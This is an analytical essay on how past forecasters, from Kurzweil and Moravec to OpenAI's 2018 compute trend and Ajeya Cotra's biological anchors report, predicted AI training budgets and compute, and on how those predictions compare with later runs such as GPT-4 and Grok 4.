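These dates are for hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected a machine to pass as human in conversation by 2029, once researchers had also worked out the software by studying the brain.

Kurzweil does assume that spending grows in one of his calculations in *The Singularity Is Near*, the one behind his date of 2045 for the "Singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability. He put the world's spending on computation at more than $100 billion a year and expected it to reach $1 trillion by 2030. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, so $1 trillion would buy at least 10²⁶, about the capacity of all human brains together. By the mid-2040s,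 $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and the same $1 trillion would buy a billion times that.

The billionfold gain after 2030 comes entirely from falling prices. Without the earlier tenfold rise in spending, the date would be only about two years later at the rate of improvement Kurzweil expected by then. The appendix puts the world's annual spending on computation already at about $1 trillion, ten times the figure in the main text, but the discrepancy hardly affects the forecast. The choice of threshold affects it more, and AI Impacts found it unclear why the transformation should wait until machines had a billion times humanity's computing power rather than happen in the early 2030s.

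As a forecast of spending, $1 trillion by 2030 was low. Worldwide capital expenditure on AI alone was approaching that rate in 2026, though a dollar was worth less then than in 2005.

Kurzweil thought money affected the pace of innovation. In the appendix's equations, knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to computing power per dollar multiplied by the resources devoted to computation. But in the equations those resources follow their own exponential curve, so no government or company can decide to speed up progress. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil 2010) describes the price trend as continuing undisturbed through war, peace, prosperity and recession.

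### What $500 million would have bought

Suppose a buyer has $500 million and not $1,000. If computing per dollar grows by a constant factor each year, the buyer gets a given capacity earlier by:

*years gained = log(500,000) ÷ log(yearly growth in computing per dollar)*

A factor of 500,000 is almost 19 doublings. Kurzweil thought computing per dollar was doubling about once a year, so the richer buyer could afford the same amount of computing about 19 years earlier.

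His formula, in which the growth rate itself rises, gives nearly the same answer:

*calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)*

The formula reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 at the end of 2022, which Kurzweil rounds to 2023. A buyer with $500 million needs only 2 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second per $1,000, which the formula reaches in mid-2003. Taken literally, the formula implies that $500 million could have bought the computing power of a brain two years before *The Singularity Is Near* came out.

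Kurzweil's own date for supercomputers was 2010. Most of the gap probably comes from what he counted as a calculation. For the figures from 2000 onwards in the 2001 essay, Kurzweil assumed specialised circuits for neural networks, which he estimated to be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than ordinary processors. He considered a 100-fold difference in cost equivalent to about six years.

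That exchange rate between time and money helps explain why neither Moravec nor Kurzweil spent much effort on the budget. When prices halve every year, being wrong by a factor of 100 about the brain's computing power, or about the money, shifts the forecast by only six or seven years. But spending matters more when prices fall more slowly, and price-performance for AI training has improved by about 1.38× a year, not 2×. At that rate, a factor of 100 shifts the forecast by 14 years, and a budget of $500 million shifts it by 41.

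Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, and an H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. So $1,000 bought roughly 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is a fifth of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed and one five-hundredth of Kurzweil's. The comparison is a little harsh, since the $50,000 includes buildings and power equipment and the units are not quite the same. Still, Kurzweil was far too optimistic about prices, and later AI developers made up much of the shortfall with larger budgets.

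### Running a mind and training one

Kurzweil and Moravec estimated the price of a computer that could *run* a mind, while later forecasts, beginning with the models in which spending grows, mostly estimate the cost of the computation needed to *train* one. The gap between Kurzweil's $1,000 and the $490 million for Grok 4 therefore doesn't mean that his forecast was off by a factor of 490,000.

Brain estimates are given in operations per second, while training runs are measured in total operations (FLOP). Kurzweil's machine, at 10¹⁶ operations per second, would take about a year to perform the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, about 60 years for GPT-4, and nearly 1,600 years for Grok 4. Moravec's machine, which is 100 times slower, would take almost 160,000 years for Grok 4. To finish a run that large in a few months, a developer has to buy or rent thousands of such machines at once, however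 cheap each one is.

Both men knew that machines could learn once and then share the result. Kurzweil described spending years teaching a research computer to recognise speech, after which anyone could download the trained patterns in seconds. Moravec's 1998 paper described something close to how AI companies now work. "Big computers at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the computer in a robot, would process large training data sets, and the manufacturer would copy the results into large numbers of robots. If the robot's brain cost $1,000, the factory machine would cost about $1 million at the same price per operation, compared with about $800 million for the hardware that trained GPT-4.

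Moravec based his date for humanlike robots on the price of the computer that runs each robot, not the computer used to train it. His objection to using a $20 million supercomputer is a good one if every artificial worker needs its own, but much weaker if the supercomputer is needed only for training, because the owner can spread the cost over every copy. A company can rationally spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run long before anyone would spend that much on the computer that runs the finished model.

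### Thirty years at one MIPS

By Moravec's account, general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, yet the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, this was because budgets had fallen as fast as prices. In the mid-1960s AI researchers had access to $10 million supercomputers, thanks to American defence spending after Sputnik. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade.

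Around 1990, a 1-MIPS personal computer cost $1,000, and there was no reason to buy anything cheaper. From then on, as computing got cheaper, people bought faster machines rather than spending less, and the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year.

Computer chess avoided the stall because it was good advertising, so manufacturers donated their best machines. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched chess positions as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. Personal computers at the time ran at a little over 100 MIPS. Most of Deep Blue's advantage came from chips that could only play chess, but it showed that a determined sponsor could get far ahead of the ordinary trend.

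In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether AI should fire most of its researchers and buy the rest better machines if computing power set the pace of progress. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of the laboratories would have gained about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. He also doubted how much useful computing power money could buy. In 1992 he had tried to run a robot-mapping program on a 4,096-processor Connection Machine, an expensive parallel computer, and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

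Moravec then made a small model of the trade-off. In it, 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and so does each one's computer. The computers start at 100 MIPS, their power per dollar doubles every year, and AI arrives in year 20. If only ten researchers remain, each with a $10 million computer, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model still left out the important part, which was how progress depends on both researchers and machines.

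In every version of Moravec's model, spending on computers is $100 million a year. Another commenter, David Villa, asked why not spend more. Villa argued that even $20 million to prove human-level AI was possible would be cheap by the standards of particle physics, and that a little more might produce machines that could improve themselves. Moravec thought the true cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that hardly anyone with money believed it would pay off. He also didn't much want a "wildly expensive crash project". Computing power grew exponentially with time but only linearly with money, so he was happy to keep working patiently towards AI around 2020.

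In any single purchase, the amount of computing rises linearly with the money spent. But budgets can also grow exponentially, and between GPT-3 and Grok 4 they grew faster than computing prices fell.

In the same exchange, Moravec wrote that Microsoft "or someone else" might decide to give its researchers much more computing power, though he expected this to speed up the work only somewhat. He had higher hopes for household robots. If they found a mass market in the following decade, he expected investment far larger than any government programme.

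## OpenAI's 2018 compute trend and the predictions that it would become unaffordable

Moravec and Kurzweil assumed a fixed budget and based their dates on the falling price of compute. By 2018 that assumption no longer held for the largest AI projects. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. Chips were improving far more slowly, so developers must have been spending more.

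Several researchers then worked out what the trend would cost and concluded that it would soon have to end. It did end, but growth had probably slowed by about the time the post appeared, when the largest runs cost a few million dollars, so developers had not reached the spending limits these researchers had in mind.

### The fifteen systems

The trend line is based on 15 systems. The earliest is AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, and the latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that Google's DeepMind published in late 2017. The rest are other image classifiers, speech and translation systems, and a bot OpenAI built for the video game Dota 2. Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for them to estimate that compute.

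OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations directly where possible. Otherwise it estimated them from chip-hours, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, which trained on two gaming GPUs for five to six days, the two methods give 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much.

Most of this growth came from using more chips at once. From 2012 to 2014, most of the systems trained on one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods let researchers spread the work over many more chips, and Google's specialised TPUs were faster than earlier chips.

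In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. OpenAI directed readers to Moravec for the history of that period, although its own data show steadier growth than Moravec described, since he wrote that computing power stayed at 1 MIPS for three decades.

In the 2018 post, Amodei and Hernandez believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Companies used most of their neural-network compute to serve users, so they could redirect some of those chips to training or buy larger fleets. The world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, which suggested to Amodei and Hernandez that "absolute limits remain far away". They thought the trend could last several more years with enough economic incentive, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the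 short term.

On this trend, costs would reach those limits sooner than their size suggests. If compute grows 11.5× a year and price-performance improves 1.38× a year, the cost of the largest run rises more than eightfold a year. Starting from $5 million, it reaches $1 trillion in under six years.

### Where the trend leads

Starting from roughly 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2017, seven and a half more years of the same growth give:

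*10²³ × 11.5^7.5 ≈ 10³¹ FLOP by mid-2025*

That is nearly 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, it would have cost about $9 trillion, roughly 20 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on capital investment in 2025.

The result depends on the starting point, because AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute even for this group. A line fitted through many systems runs well below AlphaGo Zero. The fitted line in a later Georgetown University report reaches just under 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2021. Extended to mid-2025, it reaches about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is still about 900 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

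In 2018 OpenAI's Greg Brockman said of the compute trend, to a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", using only proven hardware technologies. By mid-2023, even the lower line had reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-4, released that March, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what the prediction required.

### Pricing the trend

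Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published the first of these calculations in July 2018. The post uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI had originally published according to AI Impacts. The method needs a current cost, a ceiling and a growth rate:

*years left = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ current cost) × years for the cost to rise tenfold*

Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey therefore expected the cost of the largest experiment to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

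Carey used $10 million as the current cost, based on AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that AlphaGo Zero's hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects also used that hardware. Renting the chips for the final run at Google's public prices would also have cost about $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that, or roughly $3 million, and rounded up to $10 million to allow for earlier experiments. Starting from the $3 million for the final run alone would add about half a year to the forecast.

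Carey set a spending ceiling of $20 billion for a company, close to what Amazon and Google each spent on all research and development in a year. The private sector could then keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years, until 2022 or early 2023. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, by analogy with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, and the government could keep up for five to six years. If specialised chips made compute another 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last three to four years longer, until about 2028 at the latest. Carey mistakenly inverted a growth rate at one step, which made these intervals 7 to 9 percent too long, but correcting this hardly changes the dates.

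Carey also worked out what the trend would make possible before it ended. By a mid-range estimate, simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, so simulating 18 years of childhood takes about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Carey suggested that, very roughly, this might be enough to reach adult human intelligence if the algorithm were as efficient as the brain's. The trend would have reached that amount around the start of 2022. Grok 4 came close to it in July 2025, about three and a half years later.

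Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, agreed that spending could not keep growing at its current rate, but thought it could still rise a long way, perhaps to 1 percent of US GDP. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model uses a similar ceiling. Heim gave no date and doubted the price data behind Carey's date. It was also unclear how much of the growth in compute came from higher spending, because the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs had added a great deal of compute without a matching rise in budgets.

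The most detailed version of this prediction was *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It priced the trend at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and assumed that the chips always ran at full speed, so as not to exaggerate the cost. This method gives a cost of $1.65 million for GPT-3, close to the roughly $2 million that other evidence suggests.

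A training run on the trend line, however, would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. It would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, more than a year of the Apollo programme scaled to today's economy (about $450 billion) by October 2024, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Falling prices would not delay this much. The cost would pass US GDP five months later if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser thought that even a run as expensive as the Higgs search was improbable in the near term. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already.

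CSET's *AI and Compute* also projects the trend in terms of chips. If the trend continued, a single training run in December 2025 would occupy every AI chip in every data center for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would move that date by only a year. This is the strongest part of the critics' case, because a quantity that grows more than tenfold a year soon reaches even a very generous limit.

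| Forecast | Doubling time of compute | Cost assumption | Spending ceiling for one run | When the trend had to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 3.5 months | $10 million for AlphaGo Zero; compute becomes ten times cheaper every 4–12 years | $20 billion (company); $200 billion (government) | 2022–23; 2023–24; about 2028 with much cheaper chips |
| Heim, 2021 | 6.2 months | none of its own | 1 percent of US GDP | no date |
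| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 3.4 months | $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | no fixed figure; $13.25 billion improbable in the near term | by 2024 or early 2025 |

### The trend with more data

A month after the CSET report, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) published a much larger data set in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, covering 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since. Over five years, doubling every six months multiplies compute by about 1,000, while OpenAI's rate multiplies it by about 200,000.

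The difference arose mainly because OpenAI had measured a short period of unusually fast growth, not because its sample was smaller. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the same period, they had 31 systems and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The 95 percent interval was wide, though, from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which corresponds to growth of almost 20× a year down to less than 4×. OpenAI had too little data to tell how unusual the growth was.

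The doubling time depended heavily on the choice of endpoint. Compute doubled about every 3.3 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but only about every five months from AlexNet to Xception, an image classifier in OpenAI's own data from about a year before AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero was also an odd system to compare with an image classifier, because most of its compute went into playing games against itself to generate training data.

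Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI had combined two trends. The compute used to train ordinary systems had grown at a fairly steady rate since 2010. From late 2015, large companies also began to train a few systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. A single line drawn from the small systems of 2012 to the largest systems of 2017 is steeper than the trend within either group. The grouping is partly a judgement, because the researchers picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that matched. They say other interpretations are possible.

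Within the large group, compute doubled only about every ten months. Extending that trend from GPT-3 gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2025, less than a twentieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The researchers suspected that the apparent slowdown might be noise, and treating it as noise would have produced a better forecast.

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. It found that compute for frontier models (again, those among the ten largest when they came out) grew 6.9× a year up to June 2020, compared with OpenAI's 11.5×. After about 2018, growth was 4.2× a year without the two largest AlphaGo systems and 3.3× with them. Growth did slow, but less abruptly than OpenAI's figure suggested. Extending growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the actual 2 × 10²⁵.

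The slower rate also delays the point at which the trend becomes unaffordable, even if no one has more money to spend. A 2022 projection from Epoch AI, which Heim co-wrote, repeated Carey's calculation with a six-month doubling time. In that projection, the trend could last about 8, 12 or 18 more years, depending on how fast compute became cheaper, with a 75 percent weight on the 8-year case. If compute grows 4× a year and becomes ten times cheaper every 12 years, the cost of the largest run rises tenfold in almost two years, so it goes from $10 million to $200 billion in about eight years.

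Heim's later warning reflects the same change. Fortune (2024) reported that Heim said in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s, nearly a decade later than in the CSET report. The hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and if that figure keeps growing 2.5× a year, it will reach US GDP at about the same date. Heim did not expect anyone to spend that much, since to justify even 1 percent of GDP "the capabilities need to be quite good".

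### Why growth slowed

Epoch AI dates the slowdown to around the start of 2018, with a range from late 2016 to mid-2019. Carey's spending ceiling for a company was then still 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, so it cannot explain the slowdown. The forecast was not wrong, because Carey had presented the ceilings as upper bounds and allowed that growth might stop sooner for other reasons.

GPT-3, in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. If these are roughly right, the cost of the largest run fell between 2017 and 2020. The large technology companies could have paid far more but apparently saw no reason to.

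Epoch AI tentatively suggests that teams could scale up their training runs quickly until about 2018 because experiments were small compared with the compute available, so they could simply use more of the existing chips. Runs beyond roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. This fits OpenAI's account of researchers moving from a handful of GPUs to hundreds.

Engineering was probably another obstacle, because the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Developers had to split each model across many chips and keep data moving between them. Lohn and Musser thought this was arguably the main barrier to larger models. The global chip shortage is a weaker explanation, because it began in 2020, after growth had slowed.

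Budgets did limit individual laboratories, which can run out of money long before a project becomes unaffordable for the richest company in the world. Sevilla and colleagues point to OpenAI, which had received $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and had to pay for all its experiments as well as its largest run. To stay on the 2018 trend, a developer would also have had to increase its spending on the largest run about eightfold every year. From 2016 to 2023, that spending actually grew about 2.4× a year. If nothing else had slowed the trend, it would have become unaffordable within a few years, as the critics had calculated.

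Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would come next. In CSET's *AI and Compute*, they thought future progress would come far more from efficiency than from massive increases in compute. They noted that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive, and suggested that OpenAI had turned from training bigger models to adapting GPT-3 for products. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months after the report came out, using more than 60 times as much compute as it had for GPT-3. Lohn and Musser had assumed that GPT-4 would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and estimated its cost at about $200 million, but it cost about $78 million at cloud prices.

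No known training run has come near any of the proposed spending ceilings. Grok 4 cost about a fortieth of Carey's $20 billion ceiling, and even the highest plausible figure for the largest run of 2026, around $3 billion, is well below it. Carey based that ceiling on a technology giant's entire research budget, but this benchmark is now out of date. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Although that sum covers far more than one run, a $20 billion run would no longer take all the money a company had to spend.

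The forecasts erred in both directions. Brockman's five-year prediction was far too high. Epoch AI's 2022 projection, made after the trend had been corrected downwards, was too low. It gave about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of 2025, but Grok 4 used six times that much. In 2024 Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic, was still forecasting on the high side. Cottier and colleagues report that he expected training runs costing up to $10 billion within two years, at least three times what the public evidence suggests for the largest run of 2026.

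## Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model: a billion-dollar training run by 2025

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, modeled when transformative AI ("TAI") might arrive. One input to the model was a forecast of how much developers would spend each year until 2100. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040.

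The training run for Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, cost about half what Cotra expected. It still used slightly more compute than her figures implied, because compute seems to have been cheaper than she assumed.

Cotra released the report as a draft, and wrote in an accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that its estimates were "very much in flux". The report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, a co-author of OpenAI's post on the 2018 trend. Cotra stressed that the conclusions were her own.

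### How the model uses money

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. She began by estimating how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title.

In Epoch AI's summary, the lowest anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up, with a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. The highest, at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, counts the computation of nervous systems over all of evolution. Cotra put 65 percent of the weight on three anchors in between. These assume a neural network that needs about as much computing power to run as a human brain uses, and they differ in how much work the network must do before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Their central estimates run from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP.

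Cotra then projected how much effective compute a developer could afford each year, based on spending on the largest run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the probability that it needs less compute than the amount projected for that year. This chance is about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, and Cotra chose 2050 as her median date. She forecast that between 2025 and 2050 spending on the largest run would grow up to 500-fold and FLOP per dollar about 1,000-fold, so spending affects the dates considerably.

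### From $1 million to $1 billion

The model's starting point was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its final training run took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the run cost roughly $1 million, more than any other in a published paper at the time. Such estimates were rough, and Carey had guessed about $3 million for AlphaGo Zero, a run of similar size.

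Cotra guessed that the largest training run for an unreleased or proprietary model, such as one behind Google Assistant or Google Translate, had been two to eight times as large as AlphaStar's and had cost $2 million to $8 million. Her forecasts are for when a developer completes a run, which can be well before anyone outside the company hears of it.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's assumptions with those of a 2022 forecasting tournament, quotes a passage in which Cotra thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Cotra's figure for 2025 was $1 billion.

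Getting from AlphaStar's $1 million to $1 billion takes ten doublings, or one every six months for five years. Cotra considered this pace consistent with the recent growth in spending and with the resources of companies such as Google. Her fourfold annual growth was slower than the 2018 trend, which would have required spending to grow more than eightfold a year.

She also thought companies were excited enough about deep learning to pay for such runs before they earned much from them. Cotra expected several companies to have the budget for runs costing "a few hundred million dollars" based on promising research or very modest commercial value. That is closer to the $300 million in her conservative forecast for 2025 than to $1 billion, so this argument only partly supports the $1 billion forecast.

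If spending had reached $80 million at the end of 2021 and kept growing fourfold a year, it would have passed $1 billion in late 2023. Cotra's figures therefore imply that growth would slow to about 2.3× a year well before 2025.

### From $1 billion to 1 percent of GDP

Cotra used a different method for the years after 2025. She imagined a company that had already paid for a billion-dollar run and saw a real possibility of training a transformative model, and asked how much more it would be willing and able to spend.

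Cotra began with how much cash large technology companies held. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A few executives at such a company could therefore commit tens of billions of dollars fairly quickly to a project that looked lucrative enough.

These companies could spend more by borrowing. Their market value was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra doubted that a company could borrow much more than its whole value for one risky venture, but thought it might borrow 10 to 50 percent of that value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. If AI kept progressing, these companies would also make up a larger share of the economy and attract investment more easily. She concluded that by about 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative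 model.

Some of that money would have to pay for salaries, data and smaller experiments rather than the final training run. Cotra guessed that in the medium term the project's total cost could fall to between 2 and 10 times the cost of the final run's compute. That left about $100 billion for the run.

Sources give different doubling times for spending in Cotra's forecast. Cotra wrote that going from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 suggests a doubling time of "about two years". The template spreadsheet published with her report uses two years, as does Epoch AI's summary. Hadshar's comparison, which Cotra reviewed, lists 2.5 years as the input to Cotra's model. That figure may come from a separate spreadsheet of Cotra's best guesses.

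A hundredfold increase over 15 years is 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.26 years, which is about halfway between two and 2.5 years. Two years is the better figure to quote because Cotra gave it in the report. The choice makes almost no difference in 2026, when doubling every two years gives $1.41 billion and doubling every 2.5 years gives $1.32 billion, but by 2040 the figures are $181 billion and $64 billion.

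Spending growth eventually has to slow, so Cotra capped spending on one run at 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She had the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme in mind. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of a year's US GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. Once spending reaches the cap in her model, it grows with the economy at 3 percent a year, roughly the US average of recent decades.

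Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses Cotra's cap, 1 percent of US GDP, as a threshold and puts it at $233 billion in 2021. If the cap grows 3 percent a year, a training run whose cost doubles every two years would reach it in the early 2040s, at about $440 billion. The cap would pass $1 trillion around 2070. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, accordingly wrote in his plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, of training budgets that could grow to "$1 trillion and beyond".

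### Objections at the time

Cotra put most of her effort into estimating how much compute transformative AI would need. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she spent relatively little time on compute prices, algorithms and spending, so it was not surprising that others would disagree with her about them.

Some readers thought the spending figures were far too high. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) called $1 billion for a single run "kind of absurd", since investors had put up $1 billion to found the whole of OpenAI. It said that doubling every two years after that was "not much of a concession", because it still had someone spending $100 billion to train one AI in 2040. As a precedent, the post did cite the Manhattan Project, at the height of which the United States was investing about 0.5 percent of its GDP, or about $100 billion today.

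The comparison with OpenAI's founding capital was a poor guide, because a company that looks promising can raise far more than it started with. In 2026 OpenAI planned to spend 50 times its founding capital on compute in one year.

Epoch AI raised a better objection in its May 2022 summary. Cotra expected a rapid scale-up until 2025, but the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 had not lasted, so Epoch AI advised caution about any forecast that relied on such trends continuing for more than several years.

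One reader who commented on the draft thought it odd to tie the cap on large companies' spending to one country's GDP, since these companies increasingly operate worldwide. A cap based on the world economy might allow two or three more doublings, which at Cotra's rate would take four to six years. Cotra answered that she had considered using world GDP but would have wanted a smaller percentage of it, because she thought coordination would be weaker worldwide than within something the size of a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more historical cases for comparison.

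Cotra was quite uncertain about this and described a method she thought would be better. A forecaster could estimate the value a transformative model would create, the share its developer would capture, and the size of the largest firms, and then work out from these what a rational firm would invest.

The reader replied that developers might invest more than the calculation justified, because some of the money could come from exploration or philanthropy budgets that don't have to earn a return on schedule. Cotra agreed that this could happen but thought developers were more likely to invest less than was rational, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it and companies might be unable to raise enough capital.

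None of this affects the forecast for the 2020s, since spending doesn't approach the cap until the 2040s.

### The score for single training runs

| Quantity | Cotra's 2020 forecast | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run completed by the end of 2020 | at least $20 million | GPT-3: about $2 million |
| Largest run completed by the end of 2021 | at least $80 million | GPT-4: $78 million, in August 2022 |
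| Largest run of 2025 | $1 billion | Grok 4: $490 million |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | Grok 4: about 10¹⁸ |
| Compute of the largest run of 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Largest run of 2026 | about $1.4 billion | perhaps $0.5–3 billion |

Cotra based her price of compute on the cost of renting an Nvidia V100, about $1 an hour. The fair comparison is therefore with GPT-4's estimated rental cost of $78 million, rather than its estimated amortised cost of $40 million.

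Cotra's figure for 2020, $20 million, was about ten times too high. A secret run could have cost that much, but the top of her range for unreleased models was eight times the cost of GPT-3, or $16 million. At AlphaStar's price per FLOP, $20 million would have bought about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what Google used to train PaLM, a language model announced in April 2022.

Cotra's forecast of an $80 million training run by the end of 2021 was more accurate. No known run that year came near that amount, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 only eight months after her deadline.

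Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, a little under half of Cotra's $1 billion forecast for 2025 and well above her conservative figure of $300 million. Her forecast was in 2020 dollars, and US prices rose about a quarter by 2025, so the comparable cost of Grok 4 is about $390 million, or 40 percent of the forecast. A developer may also have completed a larger run in 2025 without disclosing it, as Cotra expected. OpenAI's research budget that year was large enough, but there is no public evidence of such a run.

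This error is small for a five-year forecast of such fast growth. Cotra expected spending to double ten times from AlphaStar's $1 million, and it doubled about nine times. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls her "pretty close" on willingness to spend, which is fair for this period.

Extrapolating past growth in training costs would have given a slightly better forecast. Epoch AI's study of training costs found that they grew about 3.1-fold (0.49 orders of magnitude) a year from 2009 to July 2022. Five years of that growth from GPT-3's $2 million gives about $560 million. Cotra didn't have this estimate in 2020, but it supports Epoch AI's suspicion that her growth rate was somewhat high.

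In August 2022 Cotra lowered her expectations slightly, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Technology companies had lost a great deal of their market value, and a billion-dollar run by 2025 now seemed "a little less likely" to her. (The same update moved her median date for transformative AI forward, from 2050 to 2040.)

Her revision was in the right direction, but money turned out not to be the main obstacle. OpenAI's research budget could have covered a billion-dollar run in 2024 or 2025, but the company was short of chips and had better uses for the ones it had.

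### Two errors that nearly cancelled

Cotra's forecasts for spending and price together imply how much compute the largest run of 2025 would use:

*$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 percent more than Cotra forecast. Her forecast was far closer than OpenAI's 2018 trend or Epoch AI's 2022 projection.

The match is partly luck. By the public estimates, xAI spent 0.49 times as much as Cotra expected but got about 2.55 times as much compute per dollar, so it used about 1.25 times as much compute as she expected.

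The sizes of the two errors are less certain. The $490 million estimate implies about 57 percent utilisation, which is unusually high. If xAI's chips had averaged 40 percent and cost $2 an hour, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $700 million. At 25 percent, the middle of Denain and Wu's range for most training, it would have cost about $1.1 billion, and Cotra would have been almost exactly right about both spending and price. The public evidence for her compute forecast is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that her spending and price forecasts were wrong.

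By 2022, Cotra thought she had overestimated the price of computing power. She had used the V100 as her standard chip, but the A100, which came out just after her report, offered two to three times as much computing power per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used. And developers had learned to run their chips at perhaps 50 percent of peak speed, rather than the third she had assumed.

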